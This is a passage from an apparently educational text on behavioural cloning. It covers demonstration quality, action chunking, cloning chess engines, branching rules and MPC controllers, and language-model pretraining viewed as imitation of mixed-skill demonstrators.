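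Whether a weak operator's demonstrations are worth keeping also depends on the kind of policy that will learn from them. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the "worse" demonstrations of the Square task to the "better" ones, a plain clone's success rate fell from 59% to 47%. A clone with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, improved from 66% to 73% on the same data.

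### Action consistency

Belkhale and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of data quality. A dataset is good, for a given learning algorithm, if the resulting clone visits the same states as the demonstrator. They measure the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and prove that

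KL(ρ_clone, ρ_dem) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · E[KL(π_clone(· | s), π_dem(· | s))].

Here ρ is a visitation distribution, π(· | s) is a policy's distribution over actions in state s, t runs from 0 to H − 1, and E is the average over the states that the clone reaches at step t. A disagreement about actions has weight H at the first step and weight 1 at the last, because an early mistake leaves the clone more time to drift. As in the bound for recoverable tasks, only disagreements in states that the clone reaches count.

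A demonstrator can reduce these disagreements by acting predictably. *Action consistency* means taking similar actions in similar states. Formally, the demonstrator's policy should have low *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. At a junction, an operator who always goes north has an entropy of zero bits, one who goes north or east equally often has one bit, and one who uses all four directions equally has two. One recording is enough to copy the first operator at that junction, but the others require many, and in real robot data almost no state comes up more than a few times. A more expressive policy class does not remove this shortage of recordings.

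Operators who are consistent are often also good, though not always. Beginners both lose time and vary their movements.

The robomimic measurements support this account only in part. To estimate consistency, Belkhale and colleagues clustered nearby states and computed the variance of the actions within each cluster. The "okay" operators had the highest variance on both tasks. But on Square the "worse" operators had the lowest variance of all four groups, even though the policy cloned from their demonstrations nearly always failed. Belkhale and colleagues watched the recordings and saw several distinct strategies, such as grasping different parts of the nut instead of its handle. They suspect that the variance of single actions misses such differences, whose effects appear only later in the episode. Average demonstration length tracked success more closely than any other measure.

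Data with more diverse states did not consistently produce a more successful clone. The last column of the table gives the average size of a cluster of nearby states, so a lower number means more diverse data. The proficient operator's data were the most diverse and produced the best clone, but the second most diverse set, from the "worse" operators, produced the worst. On Can, too, the "worse" data were more diverse than the "better" data.

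This conflicts with a simple reading of the coverage assumption, that more states always improve a dataset. An operator who fumbles for the nut from many angles visits many states but records only a few conflicting actions in each. Belkhale and colleagues likewise found, in separate experiments with artificial noise, that small datasets gained less from erratic actions than from random disturbances of the environment. Eight datasets from six people are too few to establish how strong the effect is, but they show that the number of distinct states is a poor measure of quality.

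### Human-like data in unlimited supply

Human datasets are too small and too uncontrolled to separate these influences. If a clone trained on 200 demonstrations fails, the cause may be the operator's habits or a lack of data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) therefore wrote programs that move a simulated arm in a human-like way. Their benchmark, OCBench, has 28 tasks with blocks, drawers, switches, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a bowling ball.

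Older scripted demonstrators mostly pushed each control to its limit or added independent noise to every action. The ones in OCBench draw random waypoints for phases such as grasping and lifting, then join them with a smooth curve. The grasp angle, speed, path curvature and overall strategy vary between episodes, and the program sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Like human trajectories, the resulting trajectories occupy narrow paths and include several strategies, and each action depends on a plan made earlier. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so Park and Levine can also train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations.

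A larger dataset can produce a worse clone. Policies trained on 10,000 episodes did better than policies trained on 50,000 on a task with one block, and better than policies trained on 30,000 on a task with blocks, a drawer and a window. The differences were small but statistically significant, and each result is an average over four independently drawn datasets. Earlier researchers had seen the same reversal in autonomous driving and attributed it to biases in the additional data. That explanation doesn't apply here, because the large and small datasets come from the same distribution.

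The reversal persisted with models of 540 million parameters, so it can't be explained by the network being too small to absorb the larger dataset either. Park and Levine's remaining suggestion is that a clone which has nearly memorised its data follows the closest recorded trajectory, and so stays on a path it was trained on. They did not test this, but it would fit their observation that clones kept improving long after their loss on held-out demonstrations had begun to rise. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have given a substantially worse policy.

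None of this contradicts the theorems, which bound the loss of a policy that minimises the log loss within its class. They do not guarantee that every additional trajectory will improve a network trained in another way for a fixed time. Because of the reversal, an engineer should compare dataset sizes by running the clones rather than assume that the largest set is best.

OCBench also required much larger networks than earlier scripted benchmarks. Success kept rising as networks grew to about 500 million parameters, even on tasks whose state is a few dozen numbers. Much of the difficulty of copying people may therefore lie in representing their behaviour, a condition the theory calls realizability.

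### Policies that decide again at every step

The worst failure in OCBench was by policies that observe the current state before each action. They almost never succeeded on one block task and one Tower of Hanoi task. Park and Levine trained them on the endless stream of demonstrations, so neither scarce data nor memorisation can explain the failure. Policies that predicted 25 actions at once and carried them all out before observing the state again did well on the same tasks.

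This technique is *action chunking*. At the 50 actions per second used in OCBench, a chunk of 25 lasts half a second. The robot ignores its sensors during that time, so if the block slips, it can't react until the chunk ends. Chunking came into wide use with two robot-learning systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and nearly every large robot policy since has used it. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% success with chunks and 69% without on the robomimic Square task, using the proficient operator's data.

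A robot can do better by observing its surroundings less often. The usual explanation is that errors compound, and a policy that decides once every 25 steps has fewer chances to make a first mistake.

The rival explanation is that the demonstrator's actions depend on more than the current state. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. When the gripper reached the handle, the human operator stopped for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. If the pause always lasts ten steps and the images during it look alike, the data contain ten examples of waiting and one of pulling for what appears to be a single state. A clone given only the current image learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It pulls immediately in 9% of attempts, perhaps before the grip is firm, and is still waiting after 30 steps in 6%. If it always chose the most likely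 action, it would wait forever. A policy that predicts 20 actions from an image of the approaching gripper can include the whole pause and the start of the pull.

### Testing the explanations for chunking

A *delayed policy* partly separates the two explanations. It chooses a new action at every step, so it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, but it bases each choice on an observation from several steps earlier. This delay means it can reproduce a pause, because an old image of the gripper's approach shows how long ago the gripper arrived.

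Lazzati and colleagues compared such policies on robomimic and on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. In the random-delay column of the following table, the policy drew a new delay at every step. For chunks and fixed delays, the table gives the best setting.

| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
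| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Can | 84% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Square | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking even though it did not reduce the number of decisions, so chunking's benefit cannot come only from making fewer decisions. The recordings also show human delay, since an observation from about ten steps earlier (roughly half a second) predicted the operator's action better than the current one did.

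Chunking also helps for reasons other than the operators' pauses and plans. Lazzati and colleagues estimated how much the demonstrator's actions depended on the past in each Libero task, and found little correlation with the gain from chunking. Some tasks gained a lot even though the current image predicted the operator's actions well. They attribute this to compounding error, but through a different mechanism from the usual one. They argue that chunking makes the clone act on an earlier observation, which is less affected by its accumulated mistakes and so looks more like the training data. They also prove, under conditions on the smoothness of the environment, that delays and chunks limit the growth of errors equally well.

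In Tool Hang, a task where the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, a fixed delay recovers only half of the gain, while random delays recover most of it. Lazzati and colleagues interpret a chunking policy as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, with one predictor for each delay. When they trained several separate networks and combined them, success on Tool Hang rose to 88%. In three tasks on a real arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials each, random delays again matched or beat chunking, while a fixed delay generally did not.

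All of these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people revise their movements only a few times per second, so that consecutive actions at the higher rate belong to one decision. The result was similar on OCBench, at 50 actions per second, where a policy with random delays of up to nine steps performed well but remained behind chunking.

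Changing the demonstrator is a more direct test of the explanation based on human plans. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on data from different demonstrators. The policies received only the two latest images, and the experiments varied how many predicted actions the robot carried out before looking again. With human data on four simulated tasks, an intermediate number worked best. With data from programs whose actions depended only on what the clone could see, it was best to look again after every action or nearly so. When the program for a furniture-assembly task was given hidden plans, with pauses of up to 16 steps and a random number of alignment movements, carrying out more actions before looking again was once more an advantage.

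Park and Levine ran a similar test on "Markovianized" data. The scripted demonstrator sampled a new plan at every step, so its actions no longer depended on earlier plans. The gap between chunking and deciding at every step narrowed but did not close, which suggests that both compounding error and the demonstrator's plans contribute to it.

Zeng and colleagues consider the demonstrator's plans a much more important cause than compounding error, at least with 200 or more demonstrations. They tried to reduce compounding error in the furniture task in two ways. First, they used more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations from the plan-free program, chunks of four actions worked best, but with 200 or more the advantage of chunks largely disappeared. Second, they ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which the demonstrator takes over shortly before a failure. These corrections did not change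 the best chunk length for clones of the program with hidden plans. The clones still lined up the table leg repeatedly without inserting it, and the corrections contained the same ambiguous movements as the original data.

The results are compatible if the balance depends on the amount of data, the control rate and the task. Lazzati and colleagues worked mostly with 50 demonstrations per task, and compounding error should be more serious with so few. They also found little sign that their policies' action distributions had several peaks, whereas Zeng and colleagues saw robots switch between strategies in several tasks.

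If the missing plan is the problem, a clone with a longer memory should not need to carry out actions in chunks. Zeng and colleagues found this in all four simulated tasks and in two real ones. When a robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best policy with two images of memory carried out eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75% of trials. With eight images of memory and two actions at a time, success rose to 90%, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. Extending the memory to twelve images lowered success again.

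In OCBench, by contrast, giving policies a memory of the previous 24 steps made them perform worse, even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately. Park and Levine suspect that the policies learned to repeat their own last action, which is usually a good prediction in smooth data but doesn't reflect what the task requires. The problem persisted even with unlimited data. In several of their tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a network designed for long memory, with separate encoders for recent and older images. This may explain part of the difference in results. For now, chunking is the safer choice with a standard network, and long memory is worth trying for tasks that need quick reactions.

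### What to ask of operators

*Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), a study of robots that handle wires, knobs and similar parts, gave operators instructions that address several of these faults. Operators had to move efficiently, finish most tasks within 20 seconds, pause only while something else was moving, and stop as soon as the task was done. They also had to keep the relevant objects in view of both wrist cameras whenever possible.

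A collector can also ask all operators to use the same method, such as grasping a nut by its handle or passing an obstacle on the same side. This removes a choice that the clone would otherwise have to represent, and it has no drawback when the options are equally good. It is a poor rule if the robot must later handle situations in which only the unused method works. New operators should practise before their recordings are used for training.

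Variety should come from the starting conditions rather than from improvised actions, so Belkhale and colleagues recommend varying the initial states. The BusyBox operators recorded several hundred extra demonstrations that began in poses where earlier policies had got stuck, and these helped especially with pulling wires and turning a knob. Such recordings show good actions in states that a competent operator's usual demonstrations leave out.

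Operators should also base their decisions on information that will be in the clone's inputs. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) includes this in its definition of consistency, since demonstrations that look uniform to the operator can be arbitrary relative to the policy's inputs if those lack the same cues. The Maniformer team demonstrated this with a task in which the robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up a block that was initially out of its view. When the operator gave demonstrations while standing in the room and could see the block, the clone chose the correct hand in 50% of trials, no better than chance. It chose correctly in 53% when the operator worked through the robot's camera but already knew where the block was, and in 100% when the operator first made the robot lean over and look.

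Leaning over lengthens the path, so keeping only the shortest demonstrations would discard the most useful ones in that experiment. The Maniformer team advises checking path length, continuity and duration as well as success, but keeping movements that gather information. If the equipment causes the detours, it is better to fix the equipment than to filter the demonstrations. The team recommends a total delay below about 100 milliseconds and controls that let the operator move several parts of the robot at once, which shortened two test tasks by 43% and 53%.

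Checks on demonstrations are most useful while the operator is still recording them. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that existing tools score episodes for idle time, jerky motion and unclear images, but mostly filter the data after collection. This can only remove episodes, while an operator who is told right after an attempt that the arm was idle for four seconds can avoid the pause in the next one.

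## Generating demonstrations with solvers and planners

A *solver* is a program that computes good actions by search, planning or optimisation. Its demonstrations come closer than a person's to meeting both assumptions of behavioural cloning. The actions can be optimal, sometimes provably, and an engineer can start the solver from any state, including states that no competent demonstrator would reach.

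On the dry grid, a shortest-path program works backwards from the charger. The cells next to the charger are one move away, their neighbours are two moves away, and so on until all 24 cells have a distance. The best action in a cell is any move that lowers the distance. With very little computation, the program labels every cell, including the sixteen that the east-then-north operator never enters. It can also compute how much worse each inferior move is, though cloning does not use this information.

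Most real problems have far too many states to label them all, so the engineer has to choose which ones to label. Coverage depends more on that choice than on the solver.

### From problem instances to a policy

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write or collect a *generator* of problem instances, such as chess positions, delivery problems or target points for a robot arm.
2. Run the solver on the instances. In each state, record its action and the information that the clone will receive.
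3. Remove duplicates and states in which the solver failed.
4. Fit the policy by minimising the cloning loss.
5. Measure how often the clone agrees with the solver on new instances, then let the clone carry out whole tasks, including larger ones than it was trained on.

The usual reason to clone a solver or planner is speed, since it may need seconds for a decision that a robot has to make in milliseconds. Cloning moves the slow computation to training, where it can run on many machines at once.

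### Chess moves labelled by an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess program Stockfish 16 as their solver. They took about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

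They then compared three ways of learning from Stockfish. A clone learned to predict Stockfish's best move. A second model learned the value of a position and played the move that left its opponent worst off. A third learned the value of each legal move and played the move with the highest value. The table shows results for small models with 9 million parameters. The Elo columns give playing strength relative to the clone. A lead of 250 points means an expected score of about 81%.

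| The model learns | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |
| The value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| The value of every move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |

The third model gets about 30 training examples from each position, while the others get one. When all three had 40 million examples, the third model lost its lead over the second, but both remained about 250 points ahead of the clone. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the clone's labels contain too little information. If three moves have winning chances of 80%, 79% and 10%, the clone learns only which move is best, and its loss treats the other two as equally wrong. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this.

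The clone agreed with Stockfish nearly as often as the second model did, but it was much weaker. This can happen because the agreement rate reflects how often a model makes mistakes, not how serious they are.

The largest model, which had 270 million parameters and predicted the value of every move, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people. In a tournament between programs, it was still 412 points weaker than the Stockfish labeller, so the labeller would be expected to score about 91% against it. In most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game, so chess is often unrecoverable in the sense used earlier.

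Later datasets were larger and used newer engines. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset of 54.3 billion move values for 3.1 billion chess positions, most of which Stockfish analysed for one second. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses Stockfish 17 to train a model that must produce a move for any board position without search.

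### Branching in integer programming

Integer programming deals with decisions that must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send from a depot. A solver first ignores this requirement, which makes the problem much easier, and may arrive at 2.4 trucks. It then creates two subproblems, one with at most 2 trucks and one with at least 3, and solves each the same way. This method, *branch and bound*, builds a tree of subproblems, or *nodes*. The size of the tree depends heavily on which fractional variable the solver splits at each node.

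*Strong branching* tests every candidate variable before choosing one. For each candidate, it solves both subproblems without the whole-number requirement, measures how much each one raises the lower limit on the objective, and multiplies the two increases. It chooses the variable with the highest product, so increases of 4 and 3 beat increases of 10 and 1. With 200 candidates, a single decision takes 400 extra optimisations.

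Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues cloned this rule in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Their network receives a graph that links each variable to the constraints it appears in, and picks a variable to split. For each of four problem classes, they generated 10,000 random training instances and collected 100,000 labelled decisions. On new instances, the network's first choice had the highest strong-branching score in 56.5% to 71.2% of cases, depending on the class.

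One class was set covering, where the task is to choose sets that together contain every required item, with the lowest total weight. The clone trained on problems with 500 items. The following table compares average solving times, under a one-hour limit, for the clone and the default branching rule of SCIP, an open-source solver.

| Items | Strong branching | SCIP's default rule | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
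| 500 | 17 s | 9 s | 7 s |
| 1,000 | 411 s | 60 s | 42 s |
| 2,000 | none solved | 1,677 s (65 of 100 solved) | 1,490 s (70 of 100 solved) |

The clone beat its demonstrator because the goal is a short solving time. Strong branching keeps search trees small but is slow at every node, so it is a near-optimal demonstrator only if computing time is ignored.

*Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) took this trade-off further by replacing the network with formulas that have less than 4% as many parameters and run on an ordinary processor. On small set-covering problems, the formulas matched strong branching's first choice less often than the network did (57.8% against 62.4%). But on large ones, solving took an average of 1,196 seconds with the formulas, 1,281 with SCIP's default rule and 1,515 with the network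 on a graphics processor.

Their measurements also suggest that many disagreements with strong branching are harmless. On the small problems, the network disagreed with strong branching in 38% of decisions, but its search trees were only 11% larger (137 nodes against 123).

High agreement with the expert does not guarantee a small search tree. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) construct problems that strong branching solves with 2n + 1 nodes, n of which require a decision. They prove that a policy that differs from strong branching in only k of those decisions can need at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ · n/7 nodes. For n = 100 and k = 10, which is 90% agreement, the tree can grow from 201 nodes to more than 29,000. These are worst cases, and they stress that the results do not contradict good performance on ordinary problems. But an engineer can't infer solving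 time from agreement and has to measure it.

### Controllers for robots

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the robot to compute the best series of commands over a short period ahead. It sends the first command, observes the new state and repeats the calculation. In *Behavior Cloning of MPC for 3-DOF Robotic Manipulators*, Guegan and Teo (2026) cloned such a controller for a simulated arm with three joints. Each record paired nine inputs (three joint angles, three joint speeds and a target's three coordinates) with the three torques the controller chose. For simple models, the error stopped falling after about 30,000 records.

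One small network explained 99.4% of the variance in the held-out torques. Cloning cut the computing time per decision to a third, and the arm reached its target in 84.98% of episodes under a loose tolerance, but less often under a strict one. A small constant error in the torque could cause the misses under the strict tolerance. If the controller's torque is K times the remaining distance, a clone whose torque is always off by e will stop e/K from the target. Such an error would barely increase the average loss.

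The 99.4% figure may also be too favourable. Guegan and Teo shuffled individual time steps before splitting them into training and test sets, so neighbouring time steps from the same movement could end up in both. Assigning each whole episode to one set or the other is safer.

MPC is optimal only for its model of the robot. Guegan and Teo's controller used a simplified model of the arm, and the simulator added forces to keep the simplification valid. *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks in which robots turn objects by pushing and gripping them, and had no such remedy. Its planner smoothed the physics of contact and neglected speed and acceleration, so the researchers carried out each plan in a fuller simulation and recorded the result. If the object did not end up in the planned position, they changed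 the recording's goal to the position the object had reached. The relabelled recording shows a way to reach that position, though not necessarily the best way.

### Labels from a solver that stopped early

Most solvers improve their answer the longer they run, so a time limit can make labels suboptimal, though the effect on the clone may be small. When Ruoss and colleagues raised Stockfish's limit from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move, their small model's puzzle score stayed between 83% and 85%, with no upward trend. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign patients to physicians. Labels from a solver that stopped once its solution was provably within 2% of optimal were about as useful as near-optimal labels and took roughly half the computation.

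Systematic errors are a greater concern, as they are with operators' detours. Stockfish keeps intermediate results in memory, and Ruoss and colleagues did not clear them between analysing different moves in the same position, so the moves analysed first received less accurate values than the later ones.

To find bad labels, an engineer can rerun the solver for ten times as long on a few thousand states, and check how often its action changes and how much worse the original action is. Tasks with known answers, such as chess puzzles, provide a second check. The cloned policy's agreement with held-out labels doesn't reveal bad labels, because the same solver produced the held-out labels under the same time limit.

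Giving a solver more time does not improve its demonstrations if it maximises the wrong quantity. For example, strong branching scores a variable by its immediate effect on the objective bound, and Cheng and Basu cite a proof that the resulting search trees can be exponentially larger than the smallest possible tree.

Failed solver runs also leave gaps in coverage. Guegan and Teo discarded every time step in which a solver failed to converge. If failures cluster in certain states, such as those near the edge of the arm's reach, the clone gets no data where control is hardest. The engineer should record where the solver failed and test the clone there separately.

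### Ties between good actions

On the dry grid, north and east are equally good in 16 of the 24 cells. If the program breaks these ties at random, even a perfect policy will match its choice only half the time in those cells. Averaged over all cells, agreement can't exceed 67% and the loss can't fall below 0.46, even though the robot always takes a shortest route. In test results, the effect of these ties looks like noise or a network that is too small.

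Better scoring avoids counting tied choices as errors. Gasse and colleagues count a choice as correct if it has the highest strong-branching score, whether or not the solver picked that variable. They also found that their network's uncertainty roughly rose with the number of tied candidates. Another option is to measure *regret*, the value lost by taking the clone's action instead of the best one, which is zero when the two are tied.

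A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "north before east", makes the labels consistent, but the rule must depend on something the clone can observe. Solvers often take the tied variable with the lowest index. The output of Gasse and colleagues' network does not depend on the order of the variables, so the network cannot predict a choice made by index.

Labels sometimes give equal values to actions that are not equally good for the task. Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether the mate would take three moves or five. As a result, their models sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and the game could end in a draw. To address this, they let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had values above 99%. Subtracting a small amount from the label for every extra move would also break the ties. An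 engineer can detect the problem by letting the model play on from won positions and counting the draws.

The consequences can be far worse in branch and bound. Cheng and Basu prove that two policies with identical scores but different tie-breaking can produce trees of 2n + 1 nodes and at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, respectively. For n = 20, the first tree has 41 nodes and the second has more than two million.

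Randomised planners cause a similar problem without exact ties. Zhu and colleagues first used a *rapidly exploring random tree*, a planner that picks random intermediate goals, to make two robot arms turn a large cylinder by 180 degrees. Its plans sometimes moved the cylinder away from the goal, and during most of the task, whether the arms would change their grip was nearly as unpredictable as a coin flip. A second planner headed straight for the goal and changed grip only when a joint reached its limit. As with human operators, inconsistent demonstrations made the clone worse, even though it was a diffusion policy. An engineer can detect the problem before training by running the planner several times from the same state and comparing the actions.

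### Instances unlike the real workload

A generator can be biased in ways that are not obvious from its code. Guegan and Teo sampled the target's distance from the arm's vertical axis uniformly. The ring between 10 and 20 centimetres from the axis therefore gets as many targets as the ring between 40 and 50, which has three times the area, so targets are sparse near the edge of the workspace.

Realistic frequencies are not always best either. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions, which made common openings much rarer than in real games. When they restored the original frequencies, the puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Copies of familiar positions had replaced more varied ones.

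A test set from the same generator has the same bias, so the problem appears only on instances generated differently. On Lichess, the small chess model was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Gasse and colleagues' clone did well on set-covering problems with four times as many items as in training, but its performance dropped on even larger ones. A clone trained on medium-sized problems did well on those larger problems.

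Bayramoğlu and colleagues show that training on problems of the same size as the test problems can improve results. One of their tasks was to find the largest set of points in a network with no direct links between them. Formulas trained on small networks solved 34 of 100 large test problems, with an average time of 974 seconds. Formulas trained on large networks solved 40, with an average time of 500 seconds, using a tenth as many training examples, drawn from about five solved instances. *ML4CO* (2021) also attributes the strong results it got with Gasse and colleagues' method to careful tuning and suitable training data.

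The choice of solver can also restrict coverage. *GRoQ-LoCO* (2025) trains one policy for four-legged robots on recordings from two controllers, one specialised for flat ground and the other for stairs and rough terrain.

The most direct test uses a sample of real problems labelled by the solver. If none are available yet, the engineer can vary one property of the instances at a time, such as size, and plot performance against it. *FlowStride* (2026), a study of walking robots, excluded forward speeds between 0.25 and 0.35 metres per second from the training commands to test the policy on them.

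### Solution paths without mistakes

If a solver starts every episode in an ordinary state and always takes the actions it computes, its demonstrations contain only good states. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) warn that a walking robot trained to imitate such a path is vulnerable to compounding error.

Liu and colleagues add noise to the recorded states to prepare their policy for further training, but point out that the noisy copies contain no recovery actions. Suppose a robot should walk straight ahead along a line. If a copy of the state is shifted five centimetres to the left but keeps the original action, the robot learns to walk parallel to the line instead of returning to it. ALVINN's shifted images worked because Pomerleau also corrected the steering. In principle, an engineer with a solver can make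 this correction simply by running the solver again from the shifted state. Liu and colleagues do something similar during later training, when they repeatedly search for better actions from states that occur in training.

Another method is to disturb the demonstrator. *FlowStride* recorded two expert controllers for a two-legged robot while pushing it sideways, forwards or backwards at random, about once every three seconds. The robot never fell, so the 500,000 recorded pairs include many successful recoveries.

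The states can also come from a weaker decision-maker than the one that supplies the labels. The chess positions came from people's games, which contain many blunders, and Stockfish supplied the best move in each position. In most of their data collection, Bayramoğlu and colleagues used strong branching at only 5% of nodes and a rule that needs less computation at the rest. Their data therefore include strong branching's decisions at nodes reached through choices it might not have made. DAgger goes further and labels the states that the clone reaches.

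Missing recovery demonstrations show up only when the clone runs by itself, in episodes that begin well and then drift. To confirm the cause, the engineer can start the clone at increasing distances from the usual path and run the solver from the same states. If the solver succeeds where the clone fails, recovery is possible from those states, and the clone lacks either the data or the capacity to do it.

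## Using large corpora in place of chosen experts

No solver can compute the best next sentence of a letter or the best way to fold a shirt. For such tasks, developers increasingly clone the behaviour in a *corpus*, a very large collection of recordings from many people of mixed skill. They bet that the amount of data will provide coverage, since thousands of people encounter more situations than one expert does, and that they can deal with the mixed skill in other ways.

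Filtering removes the weak trajectories. Conditioning keeps them but gives the policy an extra input, such as the operator's identity, so a user can later request a good operator's behaviour. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* tries conditioning on the anonymous operator labels in its 3,500-hour robot dataset. Averaging needs no labels and relies on many people's mistakes cancelling out.

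### Text generation as cloning

The largest corpora used for cloning consist of text. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, maximises the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. This is the behavioural cloning objective, with everyone who wrote the corpus treated as a single demonstrator whose behaviour is very inconsistent.

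The environment has no randomness, since adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. But every state contains its whole history, so two different texts never lead to the same state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. No corpus can cover them all, so a lookup table would be useless, and the model's performance depends on how well the network generalises between similar texts.

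Foster and colleagues doubt some researchers' speculation that compounding mistakes must make long texts go wrong, because their bound for the log loss doesn't grow with the horizon if the model class contains the demonstrator. They expect the observed problems to come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller, chosen set of texts. For an agent that runs commands or clicks through websites, the state also includes what the computer sent back. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), for instance, minimises the negative log-likelihood of an agent's recorded actions, given the interaction before each one. The environment can now be random, because a command may time out or a web page may change.

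### How a clone can beat its demonstrators

Suppose that in every chess position, 60% of players find the best move, and that each player errs in 40% of positions. A clone that picks moves at random, in proportion to how often players chose them, also finds the best move 60% of the time. A clone that always picks the most common move finds the best move every time, so it plays better than everyone it learned from. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, this clone always makes it too, while the clone that picks at random still finds the best move up to 40% of the time.

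Averaging replaces the assumption that demonstrators act optimally with the assumption that the most common action in each state is the best one. No single demonstrator has to act optimally, and the best action doesn't need a majority.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a clone which samples actions at their recorded frequencies can't beat the best demonstrator if every demonstrator is equally likely to have labelled each state. The clone's action probabilities are then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the clone's expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

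Users of language models avoid this limit by lowering the *temperature* τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and to 98% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the clone almost always takes the most common move.

To test the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games, limiting the players' ratings to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. They did not exceed their limits when they sampled moves at the original probabilities.

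Much of the improvement seems to come from a few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would fit with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and occasionally blundering, each in a different way.

The model with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. If so, 1500 players share weaknesses that a vote can't remove. Zhang and colleagues also stress that averaging removes errors but gives no evidence of solutions that no human expert could devise.

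The vote also can't be literal for most of the game. In a sample of a million games, most positions between move 16 and the endgame occurred only once, so each had only one recorded move to count. The network has to pool evidence from positions it treats as similar.

### Rare actions and specialist knowledge

Always taking the most common action fails if the right action is rare at any given moment. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) built an agent for a shooting game that decides 16 times per second whether to press each key. The probability of firing, jumping or reloading rarely exceeded one half, so an agent that always took the more likely option would hardly ever have fired. Pearce and Zhu sampled those actions at random and used the most likely option for movement, because sampling made it jerky.

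The vote can work even if most demonstrators are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a network of fictional facts and had simulated experts write about it. Each of the 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held independent false beliefs about the rest. A model fine-tuned on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose the most likely answer. When it sampled answers at their original probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

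Real misconceptions are often shared, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A clone can still beat its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a plumber and an electrician who each answer 90% of questions in their own trade correctly and 30% in the other would each score 60% on an equal mix. If each writes 80% of the texts about their own trade, a clone that samples from the recorded frequencies is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both trades. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the plumber and electrician are no longer equally likely to have labelled each question.

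Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, this kind of gain requires the difference in their accuracy on a subject to be positively correlated with the difference in how often they write about it. A forum where confident amateurs answer most of the technical questions would not meet this condition, and more posts from the same people would not help.

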